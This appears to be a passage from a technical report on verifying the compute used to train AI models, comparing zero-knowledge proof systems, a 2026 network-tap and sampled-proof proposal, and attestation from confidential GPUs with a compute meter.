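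A check like this is easy to leave out, as Binance's omission for its price field shows. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs of training and of model outputs had gaps that a dishonest prover could exploit. In one attack, the prover writes out the binary digits of z + p instead of z. The two are equal in the proof's finite field, but the switch can make a positive number look negative and reverse the result of a comparison.

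Some functions in a language model are not made of additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns a model's scores into probabilities using exponentials. Provers handle these with look-ups. Both sides agree on a public table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table without revealing which ones. The verifier's random challenge first combines each pair into a single number. Suppose the combined table contains the numbers 1 to 8 and the prover's hidden values are 2, 2 and 5. For a random number β, the prover shows that

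1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has one term for each hidden value, and the right side has one term for each table entry, weighted by how often the prover used that entry. A hidden 9 would add 1/(β + 9) to the left side, and no term on the right could match it because 9 is not in the table.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input to an exponential into five digits and uses a table of 65,536 entries for each digit, because a single table of every possible input would be far too big. Since e^(a+b) equals e^a · e^b, the prover can look up the five parts separately and multiply the results. Softmax is still the slowest operation to prove in *zkLLMPoT*, taking 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with just over a billion parameters.

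### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. The sumcheck method, which Longfellow also uses for age proofs, lets a verifier check a product without redoing it. Suppose the prover claims that A · B = C for these matrices:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Row 1 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Each matrix has a formula that gives the entry in row x and column y, counting from zero:

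A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, C(1, 1) is 50. The formulas also give values for rows and columns that do not exist, such as row 3. These extra values are useful because changing a single entry of a matrix changes its formula's value at almost every point, so checking one random point is almost always enough to expose an error.

1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say row 3 and column 2. The formula for C gives 121. If the product is correct, A(3, 0) · B(0, 2) + A(3, 1) · B(1, 2) must also be 121.
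2. The prover replaces the 0 and 1 in that sum with an unknown, k, and sends g(k) = A(3, k) · B(k, 2), which works out as 49 + 21k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204. It then needs only A(3, 5), which is 12, and B(5, 2), which is 17. Their product is 204, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the last entry of C is 51. The formula for C then gives 127 at the chosen point. To pass the third step, the prover has to send a false g, such as 52 + 21k + 2k². At k = 5 this gives 207, but the true product is still 204. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier chooses k from about 2^255 values, it will almost certainly detect the false claim.

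The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Sumcheck takes 12 rounds, and in each round the prover sends three numbers and the number of terms in the sum halves. The verifier then needs the value of each matrix's formula at one point, which the prover supplies by opening the commitments there. Checking an opening in *zkLLMPoT* takes work roughly proportional to the square root of the number of matrix entries, or several thousand operations for a matrix of this size.

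The prover also avoids repeating the 69 billion multiplications, because it already knows the product and needs to go through the entries only a few times. However, it works with 255-bit numbers, and committing to the entries takes a lot of computation.

As in the age proofs, the prover has to hide the sumcheck messages to keep the matrices private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that people in cryptocurrency often call any short proof "ZK", even if it hides nothing, so a developer buying a proof system should check that it is zero-knowledge.

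### Combining the proofs of many steps

Proving each step of a million-step training run separately would produce a million proofs. Recursion combines them into one. This works because checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can write the check as equations and prove that it passed.

The proof for the second step shows that the step was correct and that a valid proof exists for the first. The proof for the third step does the same with the proof for the second, and so on. The final proof covers the whole run but can be about the same size as the proof of a single step. For a compute rule, the chain could also carry a hidden running total, to which each step adds its own FLOP. The final proof would then show that the total was at most 10^25. This method gives the prover extra work at every step, because it has to prove the check of the previous proof as well as the training.

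Sun and colleagues use a simpler method, batching. They stack the matrices from up to 1,024 steps and prove them together. This reduces the average proving time from 49 seconds to 0.86 seconds per step. But the prover needs the records of all the steps at once, whereas recursion can add steps one at a time. The proving time also stops improving when the GPU runs out of memory.

### The systems and their costs

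The table lists the resources that six systems use. The figures for Garg and colleagues' system and for Kaizen, a 2024 system that uses recursion, come from the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | What the proof covers | Time to commit | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters | 3,690 s | 600 s | 350 MB | 30 s |
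| Sun and colleagues (zkDL), 2023 | One step, 10 million parameters, averaged over 1,024 steps | Not separate | 0.86 s | 0.033 kB, plus 8.7 kB of commitments | 0.19 s |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One step, 10.1 million parameters | 218 s | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues (VeriLoRA), 2025 | One fine-tuning step on one example, 13-billion-parameter model | 554 s | 249 s | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
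| Melissaris and colleagues (ZKBoost), 2026 | A whole run of 100 decision trees | Not separate | 19–53 min | 52–154 GB exchanged | Verifier takes part throughout |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | One evaluation on 512 tokens, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | About 20 MB | Under 0.5 s |

The systems from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Garg and colleagues' system proves training for logistic regression, a standard statistical method far simpler than a neural network. The figures for their system are uncertain, because *zkLLMPoT* says both that it re-ran the system and that its table uses previously published ones.

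zkDL and Kaizen proved the training of neural networks with about 10 million parameters. Kaizen took about as long to prove one step as zkDL took to prove 1,024, but they were not doing the same work. zkDL's test used a plain stack of matrix products, while Kaizen's used VGG-11, an image-recognition network that applies the same weights many times to each image.

VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues originally called zkLoRA, works with much larger models because it proves only a limited form of fine-tuning. In LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 have 80,000 entries in total, compared with 25 million in the original. VeriLoRA trains these additions in only one part of each layer, but the proof still has to cover each example's forward and backward pass through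 the whole model.

With commitments, a single example takes about 13 minutes to prove for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would take about three months on one GPU, although the developer could divide the steps among many GPUs. The published protocol doesn't list a proof for the final error calculation or for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers and requires a square root. The claim that it covers fine-tuning from end to end therefore needs closer examination.

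ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues, proves a complete training run for a different kind of model, the decision trees built by XGBoost. Each tree sorts records using a series of yes-or-no questions, and XGBoost trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Banks use it to detect fraud, for example. To save work, the prover runs the records through the finished trees and shows that every question was the best available choice, instead of replaying the training. It can check the trees in parallel, even though training had to build them in sequence.

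The times in the table are for a fast local connection. Over a slower simulated one, the largest test took 93 minutes instead of 53. The verifier has to stay online and exchange messages throughout, so a regulator could not simply pass the finished proof to a foreign government. Melissaris and colleagues suggest replacing the interactive part with a proof that anyone can check, which would take longer to produce.

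### A proof of training that proves no training

Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* does not prove that any training took place. It proves a model's score on a test, using this procedure:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves its score.

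The order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, because the weights are fixed before it sees the texts. In symbols, the developer proves that

v = L(f(S))

where S is the public test text, f is the model with the committed weights, L is the scoring rule and v is the score. The training data, the starting weights and the number of steps do not appear in this statement. *zkLLMPoT* acknowledges that this differs from the statement of Garg and colleagues, who do prove training.

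The difference is decisive for a compute threshold because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and stolen weights could all reach the required score.

Leaving out the training also keeps the method's compute needs low. The proof covers a single forward pass, so the compute it takes does not depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* presents its certificate as more efficient than earlier proofs of training, but the certificate and those proofs establish different claims.

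*zkLLMPoT* estimates its proving times rather than measuring them on a complete proof. It adds up the times for individual operations on artificial data, and some of those times are themselves estimated from measurements at other sizes. The estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model is 131 seconds.

### How much the proofs would add to training

The overhead of a proof depends heavily on the proof system and the baseline. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step. If an ordinary GPU performs the same step in 2 milliseconds, which is plausible for a network this small, the proof takes about 440,000 times as long as the step. This is close to the 500,000-fold figure sometimes quoted for proofs of training.

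*zkLLMPoT* gives a much lower figure. Its estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens is about 1,200 times as long as running the model. The run takes about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, which would take the Nvidia A100 GPU used in the tests about a tenth of a second at 40% utilisation.

This is too optimistic for training because it leaves out the backward pass, the weight update and the commitments. *zkLLMPoT* can commit to a finished model once and reuse the commitment in later audits, but ordinary training changes all the weights at every step. At the rate *zkLLMPoT* reports, committing to 13 billion new weights after each step would take about half an hour on one GPU. LoRA avoids most of this work because the original weights stay fixed.

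Proving every step of a frontier run would be infeasible even at the optimistic overhead of 1,200 times. Proving the 67-day Llama run on the same cluster would take about 220 years at that overhead, and about 80,000 years at an overhead of 440,000 times.

Proving only a random sample of steps would take much less computation. If proving a step takes 1,200 times as much computation as running it, proving 1,000 steps out of a million takes 1.2 times as much as the whole training run. That is still well above the 10% that MIRI considers acceptable. A random sample can also miss a large deletion from the record, whether the sampled steps are proved or re-run by inspectors.

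### Different arithmetic and missing runs

VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT prove calculations with fixed-point integers, but GPUs normally train large models in floating point. ZKBoost avoids this mismatch by training in fixed point. In tests by Melissaris and colleagues, using fixed point changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The models were decision trees, so the result does not show that a large language model would train as well or as quickly in fixed point.

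A developer could instead train in floating point and prove a fixed-point copy of the run. Rounding differences would build up, as in an inexact re-run, unless the developer restarted the copy from the recorded weights at every step. Even then, the verifier would have to allow some difference between the two. The copy has the same number of multiplications as the original, so it could still give a useful compute total, but the regulator would need other evidence that the copy matched the run that produced the released model. A 2026 proposal would prove the floating-point operations directly.

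A correct proof also doesn't cover other runs, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as a separate check. Even for a declared model, the proof covers only the training done after the starting point. VeriLoRA takes the original model as given, so a developer could prove a short fine-tuning run without proving anything about the 10^25 FLOP that produced the original weights.

Requiring the proof to start from random weights would prevent this, but the training data could still depend on a hidden run. If the developer used an undeclared model to generate some of the text, they could commit to that text and correctly prove every training step. The total would still omit the compute used to train the undeclared model.

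## A 2026 proposal for proving the compute total of a frontier run

None of the systems built so far can prove the compute total of a frontier run. In 2023 Shavit wrote that zero-knowledge techniques could not in practice handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that this is a limit of the existing systems, not of zero-knowledge proofs in general. Their June 2026 proposal is the most detailed design yet for enforcing a compute threshold. They measured how much some of its changes to training software would slow training, but they have not built the proof system.

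### Three sources of evidence

The design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Before the run, the developer writes a specification, which is a machine-readable description of one training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the messages between servers and the random seeds that decide the order of the data. The developer keeps the specification private and publishes a single hash:

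h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(W₀) )

Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, W₀ is the set of initial weights and ‖ joins two strings.

The traffic between servers provides evidence not written by the developer. In the stronger version, the auditor installs its own network taps, which hash the messages. The weaker version uses programmable network cards, whose firmware hashes the messages and signs the results. This version is easier to deploy because some clusters already have them, but the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer.

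The chips themselves also hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, where each link includes the previous one, so the developer cannot rewrite an earlier step without changing every later link.

### Proofs at the start and during the run

The first proof, called the genesis proof, ties the specification to a real computation. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer runs one training step on them, starting from W₀. The developer then proves that the examples came from the committed data and that the step followed the specification.

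The genesis proof does not show that W₀ was random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the initial weights to a later upgrade. Until then, a developer could start from a model that had already taken 10^25 FLOP to train, and the count would begin at zero. Shavit's rule that initial weights must come from a short seed would close this gap if the proof also showed that the developer had followed it.

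Checks on later steps work like this:

1. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record.
3. The auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
4. The developer loads the stored weights for each chosen step and re-runs it on ordinary chips.
5. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) compares the results with the published hashes and the taps' records, and produces a proof.

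A zkVM is software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly, while hiding the program's private inputs. Here it runs only the checking program, and the training step runs outside it, which greatly reduces the amount of proving. The checking program is public and works for any model. Recursion should combine the proofs into a single file of about 200 kilobytes.

Storage complicates this procedure. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, and a full run of 975,000 steps would take about 790 petabytes. The developer would have to keep only the latest steps or rebuild old ones from occasional checkpoints. But the security analysis assumes that the auditor reveals which steps it chose to audit at the end of the run, when a developer storing only the last 100 would have deleted nearly all the others.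 Auditing each batch of steps before deleting it would avoid this problem, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their security bound does not apply to that version.

### A running count of operations

The developer also publishes an upper limit on the run's compute before training starts. Every step proof then updates a counter and checks it against the limit:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step

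F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total after step t, and the checking program works out F_step from the private specification. Suppose a model like Llama 3.1 405B trains on 16 million tokens at every step. By the parameter method, each step takes

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

With F_max set at 10^25, the counter would run as follows:

| Step | F(t), in FLOP | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
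| 1 | 3.9 × 10^19 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 257,201 | 9.99997 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 257,202 | 1.000001 × 10^25 | No |
| 975,000 (end of run) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |

The counter cannot stop the chips, so the developer can keep training after step 257,201 but can no longer produce a valid proof. The regulator therefore has to treat a missing proof as a breach.

The counter adds up the operations in the specification, but the chips may perform a different number. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that took 1.5 × 10^25 for this reason. A regulator would have to decide whether repeated operations count.

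*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to count computation in hardware instead. A separate processor would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and attach this figure to the result as a "receipt". Tracing the receipts back to the random initial weights would give the total. But this requires new hardware, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

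The proposal's own counter is public, so the auditor would learn the exact total, not only that it was below the limit. Anyone who also knew the batch size could divide F_step by six times the batch size to get the model's parameter count, 405 billion. A hidden counter, like the one described earlier for recursive proofs, would avoid this privacy problem with little extra work.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic

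Like the earlier proof systems, the zkVM works in a finite field, but it checks the floating-point operations themselves. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. All three are whole numbers, so a proof system can check that the rules for combining and rounding them were followed.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 42,700 to a running sum of 5,610,000. The exact answer is 5,652,700, which the chip rounds to 5,650,000. In units of 100, the prover shows that

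56,100 + 427 = 565 × 100 + 27

and that the remainder, 27, is no more than half of 100, so 565 is the correct rounding. Real chips do this in binary, usually multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products to a 32-bit sum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Activation functions are easier to prove with look-ups, because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values.

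Matrix products take the most computation to prove. Sumcheck can prove them with little computation in exact arithmetic, but with rounding, a correctly computed result could fail the test. The checker instead has to follow each sum in the order the chip used. Doing this for every entry of a single matrix product in a 405-billion-parameter model, on 2,048 tokens, would take about 5 × 10^13 equations.

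The design checks 4,605 random entries of most matrix products. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 10^−20. If 0.1% are wrong, that chance is about 1%. Chip models add and round numbers differently, so each currently needs its own hand-built circuit.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, suggest avoiding floating point by running the model in a format that proof systems can handle directly, though they leave open whether training would stay accurate. The floating-point approach would require fewer changes from developers, who could keep their usual number formats, but it can't use the best shortcut in the field.

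### How hidden compute would show up

A developer could exceed its declared total by training a larger model, using more data or taking more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that all of these are easy to detect.

A model wider than declared has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle tree has a different shape from the one the specification implies, and opening a single weight could reveal the mismatch. A model deeper than declared has extra layers between the last declared layer and the output, so the recorded results and gradients are inconsistent. Both arguments hold only if the developer commits to the real model. If it commits to a smaller, invented one, the traffic has to expose it, because the messages on the cables come from the real model.

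The specification also fixes which examples each step should use. Suppose the developer uses α times as much data as it declared and spreads the undeclared data over separate steps. A random step then uses declared data with probability 1/α, so the chance that Q checks all miss the extra data is

α^(−Q)

| Data used, compared with the declared amount | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
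| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.3 times | 18 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 463 |

Small excesses take more checks to detect, but still a reasonable number. By the paper's estimates, checking a single operation costs at most about $12, so even 463 checks would cost less than $6,000. Detecting an excess of 30%, the margin of error that the European Commission's guidelines accept, takes only 18 checks.

But this formula assumes the record includes the steps with the extra data, and a cheating developer could delete them, as in the earlier example of re-run segments. The developer could carry out all 975,000 steps but publish records for only 257,000, with a single false step covering the gap. If so, proving 1,000 random steps would find the false one only about 0.4% of the time.

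The auditor would catch this developer through the taps. Servers exchange messages at every step, so the auditor can compare the number of rounds of messages with the number of recorded steps. Here it would see nearly four times as many rounds as the recorded steps account for. In principle, this comparison reveals even one extra step. The claim about total compute therefore depends heavily on the taps, which count the steps, while the proofs establish how much computation each step involved.

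The count could also come out too high for an honest developer. After a hardware fault, engineers return to a checkpoint and repeat some steps, and the cluster may also run tests or other jobs. In practice the auditor would need rules for this additional traffic, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the check as "a single integer comparison".

A developer could also enlarge the batch without adding steps. Chips can process several groups of examples before they exchange results, so the number and size of the messages might not change. But their contents would change, and re-running a sampled step would reveal this. Doubling the batch in one step out of ten adds 10% to the total, and a check of 50 random steps would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing every altered step.

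Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade", meaning that their method catches widespread cheating but not every deviation. Even with 1,000 checked steps, a single false step in a full-length run would go undetected about 99.9% of the time. One oversized batch hardly affects the compute total, since an ordinary step uses only about four millionths of 10^25 FLOP, but it could matter a great deal for a claim that the developer never trained on a particular document.

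### What the proposal would cost

The headline estimate is 2% to 10% of the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projection for improved software |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
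| Producing the proofs | About 0.33% | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |

The tested model has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The overhead also grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test did not split individual matrix products among the chips in a server, as large runs often do. Splitting them requires the chips to exchange messages, and the deterministic settings reduced bandwidth for some of these messages by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say in one passage that this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, and in another that the effect is probably small. They propose writing special software to avoid the slowdown.

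The hashing figure may also be optimistic. Existing software has an overhead of 1.6% to 3.3%, according to the same paper. Xia and colleagues cite a related system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later re-runs samples in trusted hardware, with a reported training overhead of 11% to 36%. The two designs differ, so this doesn't refute the lower estimate, but the higher figure comes from a working system and exceeds the 10% that MIRI considers acceptable.

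The 0.33% for proofs pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of part of a layer, 100 checks of six consecutive layers and only ten checks of complete steps. However, the security analysis assumes 1,000 checked steps to catch a run with 1% false steps almost every time. If these were complete steps, proving them would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The audit priced at 0.33% therefore does not provide that detection rate. For a compute limit alone, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that $15,000 to $25,000 of proofs would be enough, because the taps would do much of the checking.

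Even $14,000 for a complete step is probably too low, because the calculation uses 2,048 tokens, whereas the batch in the example has 16 million. Most of the sampled checks take the same work for any number of tokens, but each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all of them. The paper's formula implies that proving a step for the full batch would take over 200 times as many equations and cost about $3 million. The developer could commit to gradients for small groups of tokens and prove only some groups, but this would add another layer of sampling to the security analysis.

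Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their training overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier 500,000-fold estimate. The saving comes from proving only a tiny part of the run, not from faster proofs. At their assumed speed, the proof for 2,048 tokens would take roughly two million times as much chip time as training on those tokens at 40% utilisation.

Re-running a sample directly takes far less computing power, but it still requires a guarded room. Cankaya estimates that checking a daily sample of inference on the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, would take between 3 and about 275 server processors.

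### The missing proof of backpropagation

zkDL and Kaizen both demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation (the backward pass) for models of about 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA proves a backward pass through far larger models, although it trains only small additions to them. The outlook in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' appendix therefore goes too far in stating that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more. The paper's own review of earlier work describes zkDL and VeriLoRA as proofs of training.

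Elsewhere, the appendix makes the narrower and more accurate claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT*, published later in 2026, also calls proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

As a first target, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a proof for a transformer, the usual design for language models, with at least a million parameters. The proved gradients would have to match the chip's results exactly. A model with a million parameters would be about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They call this proof the riskiest step in their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

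### Models and traffic outside the design

Many frontier models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. If every token uses the same number of sub-networks, the compute per step is still easy to calculate. But each token's route cannot be specified in advance, so the developer would also have to commit to the routing decisions and prove them.

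Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces its own training text. The developer could commit to the random seeds for this text and prove that the model generated it. If another trained model grades the answers, that model needs a verified training run too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed rule can grade. Until someone develops this extension, the counter stops at the end of pre-training, so a developer could prove a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then cross the European threshold in post-training.

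A run across several data centres may use cables that belong to different companies. The auditor would need taps on all of them and a way to combine records from clocks that are slightly out of sync.

Even in one data centre, the taps see only traffic between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that tapping the connections between chips inside a server would be very difficult. Links between servers carry less data and are easier to reach, but observing them reveals less. Each server could therefore do extra work between messages that the taps would miss, and the auditor would depend on sampled steps to find it. An entire frontier run couldn't be hidden in one ordinary server, because eight H100 chips would need about 40 years at peak speed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

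To match the tapped traffic to the developer's records, the proof has to find each committed number among the bytes on the cable. This is difficult because Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes, and some messages contain partial sums instead of finished results. The security analysis also doesn't cover a tap that is compromised or colludes with the developer.

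Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault, which could make an honest developer look guilty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A cheating developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as these errors, and the paper leaves open how to tell them apart.

### The 36-month estimate and the response so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which means mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and say the date depends on coordinated progress on them, especially deterministic attention software, matching traffic to records and proving backpropagation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concluded that verification in data centres appeared possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Its conclusion was about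 a different scheme, with special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

No one appears to have published a prototype of the full design since June. Xia and colleagues discuss a blueprint that matches it, including the choice between physical taps and signed records from network cards. They support the general approach of committing during training and proving only samples later, but ask how far the overhead of continuous commitments can be reduced and how much assurance a given sampling rate provides. They also know of no published design that commits to a model's intermediate results as they cross the network.

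## Remote attestation from confidential GPUs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their proof system to take about three years, but data centres can already buy AI chips that sign statements about the software loaded on them. Nvidia introduced this feature, called confidential computing, with its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Companies normally use it to rent somebody else's machines without the owner seeing their data. A compute regulator instead wants assurance about a machine that the developer controls, and the developer already knows its own secrets.

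### From the factory to a signed report

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. It works with an Intel or AMD processor that runs a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment whose memory the processor encrypts. The training program runs in the virtual machine and sends its heavy calculations to the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how an H100 proves its identity. Together with the processor's part, the process goes like this:

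1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into each GPU. A chain of certificates links the matching public key to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It then combines its factory secret with measurements (hashes) of the firmware to make a second key, which signs reports.
3. The processor measures the software that it loads into the virtual machine.
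4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. Without this, the developer could send a report saved from an earlier, honest start.
5. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. Both reports include the challenge.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and follows the certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
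7. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and the virtual machine's measurement with the software it has approved.

The two reports must come from the same machine, or the developer could pair an approved virtual machine with a GPU elsewhere. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, its own service and Nvidia's. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a method that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 to link the processor's evidence to the GPU's. Both cover the same single-use challenge, the running program's measurement and a key for that launch. OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100, although its public test suite skips the GPU's cryptographic checks.

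Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists results that include whether the challenge matched, which driver version was present and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. These results describe the chip and its software, so a claim about how much compute was used has to come from a program that counts it.

### Adding a compute meter

The regulator and the developer could agree on a metering program and publish its code. Suppose a training run uses 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, the same number of chips as Meta's Llama cluster. The copy of the meter on each server creates its own signing key, and the processor's attestation report includes the public half. The regulator then knows that signatures made with that key come from the approved meter.

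At every training step, the meter calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the matrices sent to the GPUs. When the run ends, one meter could collect all the counts and sign only the statement "at most 10^25", along with the regulator's challenge and a commitment to the finished weights. Alternatively, each meter could sign a Pedersen commitment to its own count. The developer would then combine the commitments and prove that the total is within the limit, as in the three-workload example.

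A run that lasts 67 days will probably stop and restart several times, so each meter has to save its count on storage that the developer controls. Encryption keeps the developer from editing the saved count but not from restoring an old one. If a server failed on day 60 and the developer supplied the count from day 20, 40 days of training would disappear from the total. The meter could prevent this by sending the regulator a numbered commitment each time it saves, and restarting only from the count that matches the latest commitment. The regulator would learn when the meter saved its count, but not the count itself.

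The chips could also count FLOP themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has performance counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are a weak defence against a dishonest operator. Asad and Grunseid (2026) also found, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, that Nvidia's profiling software switches off its GPU tracing in confidential mode, because detailed measurements could leak protected data. A meter that relied on the counters would therefore probably need new firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that usually only the manufacturer can supply it, because the chips reject firmware without its signature.

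*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", its category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Software in the virtual machine is a quicker route. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne named Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies using trusted hardware to build credible records of how a model was trained.

Older GPUs have no protected mode, but they could still do the heavy computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model, the random numbers and the checking program in the processor's protected area while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The processor then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work. The design enforces a privacy rule on training data, but a compute meter could use the same arrangement. It would detect false results for the work it assigned, but not other work the GPU did in between.

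### What the signatures prove

If every check passes, the regulator knows that hardware with certified keys loaded particular firmware and a particular virtual machine containing the approved meter. The developer therefore cannot quietly replace the meter with one that counts half the operations. But the regulator still has to infer that the meter counted correctly and that no work bypassed it.

Attestation does not find mistakes in the code. Binance's faulty solvency program would have passed attestation, because the flaw was in the published version. So someone has to review the meter, including how it treats unusual number formats and repeated calculations.

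The measurement also describes the software only at launch, and a program can go wrong afterwards. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that confidential execution does not prevent vulnerabilities within an application. Such vulnerabilities are more serious than usual for a compute meter, because the developer's training program would run beside it in the same virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. A cloud customer normally trusts the software in its own virtual machine, but the meter would need protection from the training program.

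The regulator could approve the training program as well, but developers change their code often and want to keep it secret. A better design would put the meter in a small, separate layer that controls all access to the GPU, so that the developer could change the training code without changing the meter's measurement. That layer would need its own security review.

Gu and colleagues found that the server's ordinary software, outside the virtual machine, could also interfere by reordering, repeating or dropping some control messages to the GPU, although it could not forge their encrypted contents. They reported this to Nvidia. A meter should therefore count work that the GPU confirms it has finished, because a message sent to the GPU may not lead to completed work.

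The biggest inference is that the meter recorded all of the developer's computation. In Nvidia's cloud design, a model stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation and a separate service releases the key, so a machine that fails cannot run the model. A compute regulator cannot enforce metering by withholding a key, because the developer already has its own data and weights and can use them on a server with no meter. Establishing whether every chip has a meter is a separate problem. A metered run could also start from previously trained weights, which is the same gap as in the genesis proof.

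### The cost of protected training

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes trusted hardware as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. The difference is large even by the most optimistic estimate for such proofs, which is that proving a language model's calculations takes about 1,200 times the original work. But measurements of the hardware's overhead vary greatly.

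Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Asad and Grunseid tested larger models on eight B200 chips in one server.

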